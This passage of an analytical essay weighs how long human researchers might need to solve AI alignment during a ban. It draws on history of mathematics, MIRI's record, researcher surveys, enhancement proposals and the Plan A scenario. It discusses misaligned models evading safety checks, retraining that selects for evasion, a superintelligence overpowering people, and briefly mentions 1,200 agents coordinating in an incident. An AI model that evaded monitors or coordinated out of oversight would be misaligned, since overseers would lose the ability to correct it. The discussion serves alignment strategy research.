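Some biases make these estimates too pessimistic. Conjectures that people solve quickly rarely become famous, and Hisano and Sornette think their sample lacks many that took between a few years and a few decades. The times also vary widely. In a table from *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the Adams conjecture took eight years to prove and the Heawood conjecture took 78.

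The number of years a problem has stayed open also doesn't show how much effort went into it. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, notes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. Slow progress in alignment theory could likewise partly reflect limited effort.

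Bergal points out another bias, in the opposite direction. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the ones they remember look easier than conjectures in general.

A constant yearly rate also implies that an unsolved problem's age doesn't affect its chance of being solved in the next year. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. This problem, which is still open, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their figure equals the chance of solving a new conjecture within 53 years, counted from 1971, when P versus NP was posed. But it had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years when they made the estimate, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12.

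With a 117-year half-life, each of the five problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda would have had a 7% chance of being resolved in its first 12 years, and the chance of resolving at least one would have been 30%. Researchers largely solved one, which is slightly better than expected but could easily be luck. If a lifting condition required solving three such problems and progress on each were independent, the chance of meeting it within 30 years would be below half a percent. That figure is probably too low, because one new idea might solve several problems.

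Both samples predate AI systems that can prove important theorems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed this problem about prime numbers in 1859, and it is part of Hilbert's eighth problem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that independent groups checked the proof by computer and certified it. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, and labelled 510 of them fully resolved. Recent solution times therefore don't measure how fast people work without AI.

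But on the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked on without AI for almost 12 years. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, calls it credible and without major gaps. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says mathematicians are still working through the 900-page draft. If the proof holds up, one person will have solved in almost 12 years a problem that had gone unsolved for 155 years before he started.

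People can also learn to manage without a solution. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) argues that P versus NP matters less in practice than it seemed to in the 1970s. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is one of the hard problems it concerns. Every known method is extremely slow in the worst case, but the largest cases people have solved are now about a thousand times as big as they were then. Alignment researchers might similarly find methods that work without a general theory. However, a misaligned superintelligence might look for the cases in which a safety method fails, whereas route-finding has no such adversary.

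### Vague ideas that people made exact

A mathematical conjecture is an exact statement, but researchers have not yet stated much of the alignment problem exactly. They still have to define what it means for a program to have chosen differently, or for an agent to accept correction. In two well-known cases, mathematicians turned a vague idea into an exact one.

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement follows from the rules of logic. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of "mechanical procedure". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently gave a definition and a proof. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Kurt Gödel had found Church's approach unconvincing, but Turing's persuaded him. The theory of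 formal logic already existed, and a bad definition could do no harm beyond delaying the proof.

Mathematicians took far longer to formalize probability. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out in 1654 how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, but Andrey Kolmogorov did not publish the modern axioms until 1933. Without such axioms, reasonable people could get different answers to the same question. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is a half, a third or a quarter, depending on how one picks the chord. Kolmogorov's axioms require anyone posing such a question to specify the probabilities first. They rely on measure theory, a general theory of length and area that mathematicians did not develop until around 1900. Mistakes in the meantime were survivable, and insurers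 used probability profitably long before it had axioms.

How long each problem took depends on the starting date. Computability took eight years from 1928, but 36 from 1900, when Hilbert had already asked for a finite procedure in his tenth problem. Probability took 279 years from Pascal and Fermat's first letters in 1654, but only 33 from 1900, when Hilbert included its axioms in his sixth problem. Both took less than forty years once a leading mathematician had asked for an exact theory. These are two well-known successes, though, and a researcher who poses a vague problem can't know whether the tools to solve it exist yet.

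### Fields held back by a wrong concept

In the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, which defined absolute rest. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found none. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré then worked out most of the equations of special relativity but kept the ether. Albert Einstein abandoned it in 1905, 18 years after the experiment. Throughout that time, physicists could repeat a failed experiment without danger.

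A commenter on MIRI's (2024) strategy update uses this case to argue against despair. The commenter thinks that only ten to twenty people have tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them share the same basic assumptions. Progress in such a field can look impossible until somebody changes the assumptions, and can then come suddenly. The commenter therefore thinks people might solve technical alignment within ten years.

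Researchers may also misjudge how close they are to a solution. *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment* cites Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away only two years before he and his brother achieved it. But this example shows only that pessimism is weak evidence that a solution is far away, and many people who were equally pessimistic were right.

Astronomers took much longer to correct their wrong concept, the Earth-centred system that Ptolemy set out around 150 CE. Copernicus proposed a Sun-centred system in 1543, but most astronomers rejected it. According to If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, opinion began to change only after Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. That was in 1610, 67 years after Copernicus's book and more than 1,400 after Ptolemy. The moons showed that not everything goes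 around the Earth, though they did not prove that the Earth moves. In 1543 astronomers had the geometry they needed but no physics to explain how the Earth could move without anyone feeling it. A wrong prediction about Mars did no harm, and they could look again the next night. MIRI uses the case mainly to argue that people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets fairly well, so astronomers had good reason to trust it even though it was false. The Statement on Superintelligence relies on a scientific consensus, but this case shows that a consensus can be wrong for centuries. Interpretability is probably alignment's nearest equivalent to the telescope, which helped disprove Ptolemy's system.

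### Funded engineering programmes

Governments have sometimes solved hard technical problems within a decade. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. President Kennedy called for a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969.

Much of the basic theory was known when both programmes began. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and understood how a chain reaction would work. Isaac Newton's laws describe a flight to the Moon, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the basic equation for rockets in 1903. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years from 1903 to the end of Apollo, nearly all of them at NASA and its contractors after 1958. This figure is an AI model's rough estimate of the scale.

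Engineers in both programmes could also learn from failure. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists found that their first design for a plutonium bomb would not work, so they switched to another and tested it a year later. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft.

The Manhattan Project faced one possible failure that nobody could have learned from. Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others understood the relevant reactions well enough to calculate that it would not. But such calculations can go wrong even when the theory is good. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one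 of its ingredients. Alignment researchers would need to make a similar prediction about the first superintelligence, and they have much less theory to base it on.

### Whether new fields need 30 to 40 years

One reader of Soares's argument that researchers' efforts don't simply add up thinks new and demanding fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In this reader's account, the founders' ideas attract young researchers, who at first only add details. A later generation then needs 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticisms and find common ground between rival founders. The reader counted alignment as 10 to 15 years old, concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35, and knew of no case in which anyone had shortened the process. But subtracting 10 to 15 years from 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30. If alignment began with the 2014 agenda, 18 to 28 years would now remain, and if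 it began with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, only 5 to 15 would.

There is some evidence for the proposed mechanism. Pierre Azoulay and two other economists found in 2019 that when a leading biomedical scientist died early, outsiders began to publish more in that scientist's field. But the reader gave no list of fields, and exceptions are easy to find. Biologists worked out the genetic code by 1966, 13 years after the discovery of DNA's structure. Physicists took about 25 years to get from Max Planck's first quantum hypothesis in 1900 to quantum mechanics. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but most geologists did not accept that continents move until the late 1960s. These fields all succeeded eventually, so they provide no evidence about fields that never did, such as alchemy.

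Thirty to 40 years is a plausible middle estimate, but there is little reason to treat it as a minimum. A field can also mature without solving its central problem. Complexity theory has had agreed definitions and methods for decades, but P versus NP remains unsolved. In information theory, Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how much data a noisy channel can carry, but engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to his limit until 1993.

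### Which kind of problem alignment is

Researchers often discuss the difficulty of alignment using a scale by Chris Olah, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP to impossible. They disagree partly because some read the scale as a measure of total effort, while others think it describes the type of safety problem.

Alignment now looks more like the problem of making a vague mathematical idea exact than like the Apollo programme. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people have no "science of artificial minds", and the open problems from 2014 support this. An alignment programme on the scale of Apollo could fund many experiments, but its managers could not write a specification for the finished product the way NASA's managers could.

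People who are more optimistic compare alignment with steam engines. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, more than a century before anyone understood the theory of heat engines. People learned from explosions and made the engines safe with safety valves, better materials and inspections. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that this took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as saying that people are up to the challenge if they only have to train away faults that are easy to detect. The essay suggests that in such an easy world, tests on weaker models would carry over reasonably well to real situations, and AI would improve slowly enough for people to use the results. It argues that companies could fail even then, because they don't take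 the risk of extinction seriously enough.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* also says that anyone who puts alignment in the same class as P versus NP must believe that much of today's work will not help with superintelligence, and that a solution requires some abstract advance that few people are working on or able to make. The essay calls this somewhat implausible, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions. As with the counts of researchers, people disagree mainly about whether today's methods will carry over to a superintelligence.

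According to the essay's guess, people have put about 10,000 person-years into alignment and are 10% to 20% done, which would leave 40,000 to 90,000 still to do. The 600 researchers in McAleese's count would need 67 to 150 years to do that work, while the 6,000 that a budget like CERN's could support would need 7 to 15. Both estimates assume that people can divide the work and know what to do next, as Apollo's engineers mostly did. If alignment is more like P versus NP, neither estimate applies, because few people are qualified for such abstract work and nobody knows how much is left.

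## What researchers expect, including MIRI's pessimism and its critics

MIRI has worked on alignment for more than twenty years, and its leaders now doubt that people could align a superintelligence even with centuries to prepare. They came to this view gradually and have given several reasons for it, only some of which a ban would remove.

### How MIRI lost hope

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. After looking into the question, he decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its main work in 2013.

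For a few years MIRI predicted its progress on the 2014 agenda and later scored the results. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives the figures on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress).

| Area | 2015: predicted | 2015: result | 2016: predicted | 2016: result | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
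| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trusting a successor (Vingean reflection) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Specifying values | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI was not too optimistic overall. Its predictions and results both total 13 for 2015 and 15 for 2016, though adding up such scores is crude. It was much worse at predicting where progress would come, and only five of its ten predictions were exactly right. Work on trust in successors went far better than expected in 2016, mostly because MIRI had begun to use probabilistic methods in place of proofs. Progress on error tolerance fell short of expectations in both years. MIRI marked its own work, and two years is a short record, but even people at the centre of this programme could not tell a year ahead which problems they would make progress on.

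The same update announced a change of direction. MIRI's senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any large conceptual breakthrough. They still gave medium-to-high odds that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. They were also fairly hopeful about alignment, and planned to explain why a major research effort lasting several years might be necessary and "not too far off from sufficient".

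MIRI continued its agent foundations work but began a second, more engineering-heavy programme. There it sought a new basis for AI that people could understand from the start, without the training procedure that produces today's networks. MIRI kept most of this work private because it might have helped others build AGI.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the new programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. He and some colleagues still had some hope for the theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly for a field with a deadline.

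This failure is limited evidence about what a long ban could achieve. The programme lasted under four years, and Soares abandoned it partly because of a deadline that a ban would postpone. According to MIRI (2024), the institute's spending on all its activities peaked at about $7.7 million in 2020, less than 1% of CERN's annual budget. Because the research was private, outsiders also can't check which of Soares's three explanations is right.

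In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, and after the release of ChatGPT politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. In a poll from late 2023, most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years. The median estimate was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, though one researcher estimated 52 years.

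By December 2024, MIRI was saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

### Three different reasons for pessimism

MIRI combines three claims that are easy to confuse: most researchers are working on the wrong problems, there is too little time, and no theory of alignment will be reliable until someone has tried it on a superintelligence.

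A ban would give researchers more time. If AGI is nine years away and solving alignment takes thirty, a thirty-year delay would be enough, as long as the research continues.

The complaint about the field's direction is that researchers mostly study topics other than the core difficulties, or make assumptions that remove them. A fair example is Carey and Everitt's assumption that people can still shut down everything an agent has built. A ban would give funders time to correct the direction, though the correction would not be automatic.

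This complaint was once Soares's main reason for pessimism. In the discussion of the 2024 update, a defender of MIRI quotes a 2022 essay in which Soares calls alignment "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field". He thought people would probably have to master the theory of intelligence before spending much time with real general intelligences, but that alone did not destroy his hope. He lost it because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts.

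Yudkowsky went further in a tweet reposted in the same discussion, saying he no longer believed that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He argued that academic institutions can't tell real alignment research from bogus research, so people would need to become more intelligent first.

The third claim is in the book's online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, where Yudkowsky and Soares say that people probably wouldn't have much trouble solving alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But they also say that people would very likely settle on a wrong answer, even after three hundred years of work on theory, if they couldn't watch what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

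MIRI's forecast thus went from several years of research in 2017 to possibly more than three centuries in 2025. The change followed real disappointments, but nobody had observed a superintelligence in the meantime. A forecast that changes this much in eight years is a poor guide to how long a ban should last.

### The first-attempt argument

The claim about three hundred years matters most for a ban, because if it is right, delay alone can't meet a lifting condition that requires a reliable method. It depends on three premises:

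1. Scientists usually settle on a wrong theory first and correct it only when observations plainly contradict it.
2. For the alignment of superintelligence, the decisive observations can come only from a superintelligence.
3. If the theory is wrong when people first rely on it, the superintelligence kills them, so nobody can correct it.

So extra years of preparation don't help much. Suppose an alignment method depends on ten assumptions. People can test eight of them on weaker systems, and after enough research they are certain of all eight. They can test the other two only on a superintelligence, and each has a 50% chance of being true. The method then has a 25% chance of working, and three hundred years of research wouldn't raise that unless people found a theoretical reason to be more confident in the last two.

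The first premise describes a tendency with exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with astronomers' long attachment to an Earth-centred system, but they also point out that Einstein worked out general relativity mainly by thinking, long before anyone compared clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. He needed only a little evidence, including a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Mathematicians also find mistakes in proofs without experiments. So the more of an alignment theory researchers can turn into mathematics, the less the premise applies, though they would still need evidence that the mathematics describes the real system.

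Optimists mostly reject the second premise. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment has become easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn each time. Capabilities have grown smoothly, so each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, similarly says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

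This is a good reply if companies keep building stronger systems, but it is weaker under a ban, because a ban would forbid building the systems between today's models and a superintelligence.

The people who lift the ban could still proceed in small steps. If the monitored project in MIRI's draft agreement could test one of the two remaining assumptions on a system still too weak to do great harm, the chance of success in the example would rise from 25% to 50%. The other assumption might not be testable this way, for example if the system is like the obedient Decker in Alexander's story.

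The third premise requires that a misaligned superintelligence could quickly overpower everyone. Garriga-Alonso thinks no new model will gain such an advantage, because models take a lot of capital to build and improve fairly slowly during training. A working solution to the shutdown problem would also make other mistakes survivable, so only that solution would have to work the first time.

If untested theories about superintelligence are usually wrong, MIRI's own theory of how a superintelligence would behave could be wrong too. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, makes a related objection in the discussion of MIRI's update. He doubts that anyone can be so certain this far ahead about how hard alignment is. He recalls thinking in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident in the opposite direction, because it expected to solve both AI and alignment quickly.

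The objection weakens MIRI's forecast more than its case for caution, because years of unnecessary delay would be less harmful than a false assurance, which could lead to the loss of everything. Dai himself puts the chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure at about half, and he thinks this is more than enough to justify a pause.

The first-attempt argument is therefore a good reason to expect that a ban followed by a single leap to superintelligence would fail. It is a weaker reason to expect failure if people use the ban to develop a theory, then test it in small steps and keep a reliable means of shutdown.

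### Researchers who are more hopeful

Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the institute's move to policy in a footnote to its 2024 update. She accepted that a short campaign for regulation could help, but thought that research was MIRI's real strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more experimental work and more research to support safety standards, and expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at the laboratories than by waiting for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her disagreement was about how MIRI should use its staff, and she did not say how long alignment would take.

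The commenter who compared alignment with relativity, and thought ten years might be enough, disagrees with MIRI about this. The commenter explicitly leaves open the possibility that people without cognitive enhancement could succeed, and suggests that MIRI is too attached to its own framing of the problem. If conceptual progress comes as suddenly as the commenter believes, ten years without visible results is weak evidence of failure. However, the ten-year estimate isn't based on a calculation, and a field making no progress would look the same as one whose progress stays invisible until the end.

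Sam Bowman of Anthropic agrees with the pessimists that solving alignment definitively could easily take many years, but he doesn't think early AGI requires a definitive solution. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he compares his plan to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers would train a model and examine it with many methods, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If they found a sign of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again until the signs disappeared.

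How well this works depends on whether the methods fail independently. Suppose one training attempt in ten produces an aligned model, and a misaligned model has a 30% chance of getting past each of six checks. If the checks are independent, fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand gets past all six, and under 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. But if the checks share blind spots, so that one misaligned model in ten gets past all six, almost half of the models that pass are misaligned.

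Bowman expects half a dozen well-made checks to be enough for systems about as capable as human experts. He concedes that retraining many times against the same checks gradually selects for models that evade them, and he expects the approach to start failing for systems that reason much better than people. He hopes early AGI will be able to automate much of the safety research by then. His plan relies on AI to help align a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that people could do so by themselves.

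Several other researchers have become more optimistic because language models turned out to be easier to align than they had feared. In the 2010s, many expected powerful AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo's successor did by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody knew how to teach such a system what people value. Language models learn much about human values from the text they train on. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

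The optimists at the laboratories are more cautious about superintelligence. Leike says researchers are still working on "easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger is positive about the alignment of current models but very worried about later ones. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. He thinks methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but he too thinks many of them will stop working once models are far more capable than people. They said this in late 2025 and early 2026, months before 1,200 agents coordinated in the Hugging Face incident.

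Little of this optimism applies to human-only research under a ban, because it comes from working with each new generation of models and from using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI. A strict ban would stop both. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the laboratories will probably align their systems and that people with only paper and old models would not succeed.

### Surveys of alignment researchers

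Individual opinions may be unrepresentative, so surveys should give a better picture. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the most relevant one in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, and recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

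In a later open letter, AE Studio says that fewer than one in ten respondents believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. Respondents also doubted that current research covers the range of plausible approaches, which supports part of MIRI's complaint. More than 60% favoured pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

Respondents were considerably more optimistic about making significant progress before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly believed the rest of the field did. They considered interpretability and testing the most promising directions, and were least excited by theoretical approaches such as corrigibility and provably safe designs.

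The open letter calls these people "top alignment researchers", which overstates their experience. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had worked in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they helped to lead an alignment organisation. People who read LessWrong and volunteer for a survey may also differ from other alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues favour neglected approaches, so the finding that existing ones are inadequate suits their own plans.

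The question about being on track also combines difficulty with time. A researcher who thinks alignment needs 30 years and expects AGI in 10 would disagree with the statement, and so would one who thinks people could never solve alignment. Only the second believes a ban would fail.

The newer *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* does not cover the subject. It gives the answers of 59 people who attended a private summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

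The organisers asked respondents to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents may have thought that research already had enough money or would come too late, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they expected it to fail. The organisers didn't ask whether people could solve alignment, with or without a ban.

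Critics pointed out that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion. One estimated that it represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another thought a good sample would need to include the fiercest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky.

Surveys of current alignment researchers also leave out some people at both extremes. Garriga-Alonso stopped doing alignment research because he thought the problem was nearly solved, while Yudkowsky and Soares stopped making research their main work because they had lost hope. Those who remain are more likely to believe that the problem is difficult but that their work could help.

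Researchers' opinions are useful evidence that alignment is unsolved and that many of them consider present methods inadequate, but much weaker evidence about how many years solving it would take. No survey described here asked that question, MIRI could not reliably predict which of its problems would advance within a year, and Berg's respondents misjudged even what their colleagues believed.

### Making the researchers smarter first

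Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development, and then they want people to become more intelligent before trying to solve alignment. They don't conclude that people should never build a superintelligence. Soares has also argued that it would be easier for regulators to tell whether enhancement has worked than whether an AI is safe.

Their case, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the first premise of the first-attempt argument. Alchemists sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold, but a sufficiently careful thinker could have noticed that feeling close was different from knowing how. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would eventually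 expect an idea to work only when it actually would. Even then, they think a large number of such researchers would need years or decades, and they call it very uncertain whether the plan would work.

Enhancement would not change the other two premises. Smarter researchers might draw better conclusions from weak systems, but they would still have no superintelligence to observe, and a mistake would be just as deadly.

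*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page, lists several possible methods, most of which change or select genes before birth. In embryo selection, parents create several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Animal breeders use a standard formula for the expected gain:

*gain = i × r × σ*

Here *i* is the expected gap between the best embryo and the average, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. σ is the standard deviation among embryos of the same parents, commonly assumed to be about 7.5 IQ points, and *r* is the correlation between an embryo's predicted and true genetic potential. A perfect prediction would add about 11.5 points, while one that captured a tenth of the genetic variation would have a correlation of about 0.32 and add fewer than 4 points.

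Iterated embryo selection repeats selection over several generations without waiting for anybody to grow up. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. Five rounds might add more than 50 IQ points if prediction were perfect, though each round uses up some of the genetic variation. Iterated meiotic selection would choose among cells as eggs and sperm form, so the laboratory wouldn't have to make a new embryo each time. Germline editing would change the DNA directly.

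Commenters on MIRI's update disagreed about how much gene editing could raise intelligence. One said editing couldn't push it above the normal range, because thousands of genes each have a tiny effect. Another replied that small effects just mean more edits are needed, and that the variants already known could add about 30 IQ points in an embryo and probably much less in an adult. Nobody has tested this, and making many accurate edits in one embryo is still a major technical challenge.

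Making adults more intelligent would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Proposals include editing genes in the living brain and connecting brains to computers, but nobody has shown that either makes a healthy person substantially more intelligent. Each trial could take months or years, and adult brains are much less flexible than children's. Whole-brain emulation, or uploading, would copy a person's brain into a computer. It would require far more detailed scanning than anyone can do now, and one critic objects that the computer's owner would have absolute power over the person inside it.

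The AI researcher Beren Millidge estimates that the genetic route would take at least 40 to 50 years. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans, and no artificial womb has supported an animal from fertilisation to birth. He expects the whole set of technologies to take 15 to 30 years to reach wide use. The resulting children would then need about 20 years to grow up and start doing important research, and the research itself would take a few more years.

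His estimate assumes spending a trillion dollars a year, about as much as the AI industry spends on data centres, to produce ten million enhanced children at $100,000 each. Alignment research would need far fewer. At the same price, a thousand children would cost $100 million, and ordinary pregnancies could replace the artificial wombs. A small programme might therefore begin sooner, but even children conceived tomorrow would not turn 20 until about 2047.

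### For and against enhancement

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, now works on human intelligence amplification. *HIA and X-risk part 1* sets out his case for it, which includes a reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent would presumably not reduce the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it probably helps. One could reasonably reject the first premise, because a slightly less intelligent humanity might have taken much longer to invent AI.

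His argument about one-shot problems is better. Somebody trying to build AGI without caring about alignment can learn from repeated failures, but somebody trying to build an aligned AGI may get only one attempt and so must rely on theory instead. Being better at coming up with difficult ideas should therefore help the careful builder more than the careless one. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that enhanced people could provide many of the benefits people want from AGI, such as cures for diseases, which would reduce the temptation to build it. AGI developers would also find warnings harder to dismiss if they came from many obviously brilliant people.

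He accepts the objection that some enhanced people would work on making AI more capable, but answers that this would reveal a fault in society that needs more intelligence to fix. That is not very reassuring, because the harm could come before society fixes the fault. A ban would reduce this danger for as long as governments could enforce it.

Millidge thinks enhancing human intelligence makes the alignment problem worse. A society that creates millions of people far more intelligent than everyone else will come to depend on their decisions, so it needs them to have good values. Developers can copy an AI, pause it, return it to an earlier state, control everything it learns, and read at least some of its reasoning, but they can't do any of this with a person. People also have selfish drives and sometimes scheme, and those who gain power often behave worse over time. An experiment on how genes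 affect character would take 20 years and raise serious ethical problems. He argues that if people can't align machines they control so completely, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They expect trust problems to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, the enhancement is gradual, and the institution is well designed. They accept, however, that worries about a power grab are reasonable.

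The two sides are partly discussing different projects. Millidge's objections are strong against a plan for ten million people a year with IQs that might reach 300, because nobody has data on how genes affect character at that level. They are weaker against a plan for a few thousand researchers who match or slightly exceed the most capable people who have ever lived. Humanity has some experience with people like that, and most of them have not tried to take over the world. But a small group that alone understood how to build a superintelligence would have much more power than von Neumann ever had.

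Training alignment researchers for longer would be cheaper and require no new biology. One commenter on MIRI's update points out that students routinely spend five or six years on two degrees, yet nobody has tried an alignment programme of that length. Its first graduates could start work about fifteen years before a child conceived today. If Yudkowsky is right about the limits of unenhanced people, such training would not be enough, but a long ban would leave time to try both training and enhancement.

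## How long a ban could hold and how a solution would be recognised

Enhancing researchers, or training them for longer, would help only if a ban lasted for decades. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed forecasts, doubts that one would. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. They recommend this plan. They give anything like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening, as 80,000 Hours reports in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo.

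### Why Plan A has a deadline

In the scenario, the two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips, partly through sales records, and move them into data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the governments don't wait as long as it takes.

The main reason is that the authors expect the agreement to weaken over time. In the comments on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team estimated about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or become much weaker by 2040.

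Hidden chips also limit the time available. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% could secretly train a dangerous AI, which the authors calculate would take somewhat more than a decade. The team member gave a 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. These figures come from a model of AI progress that nobody can test yet. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

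Cheating also gets easier as chips and algorithms improve. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find them. If a ban slowed the halving to once every three years, reaching that point would take thirty years.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict publication of new learning algorithms. An author replied that limits on what researchers may say would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety arguments. If both are right, secrecy would give researchers more time but leave fewer people able to check their work.

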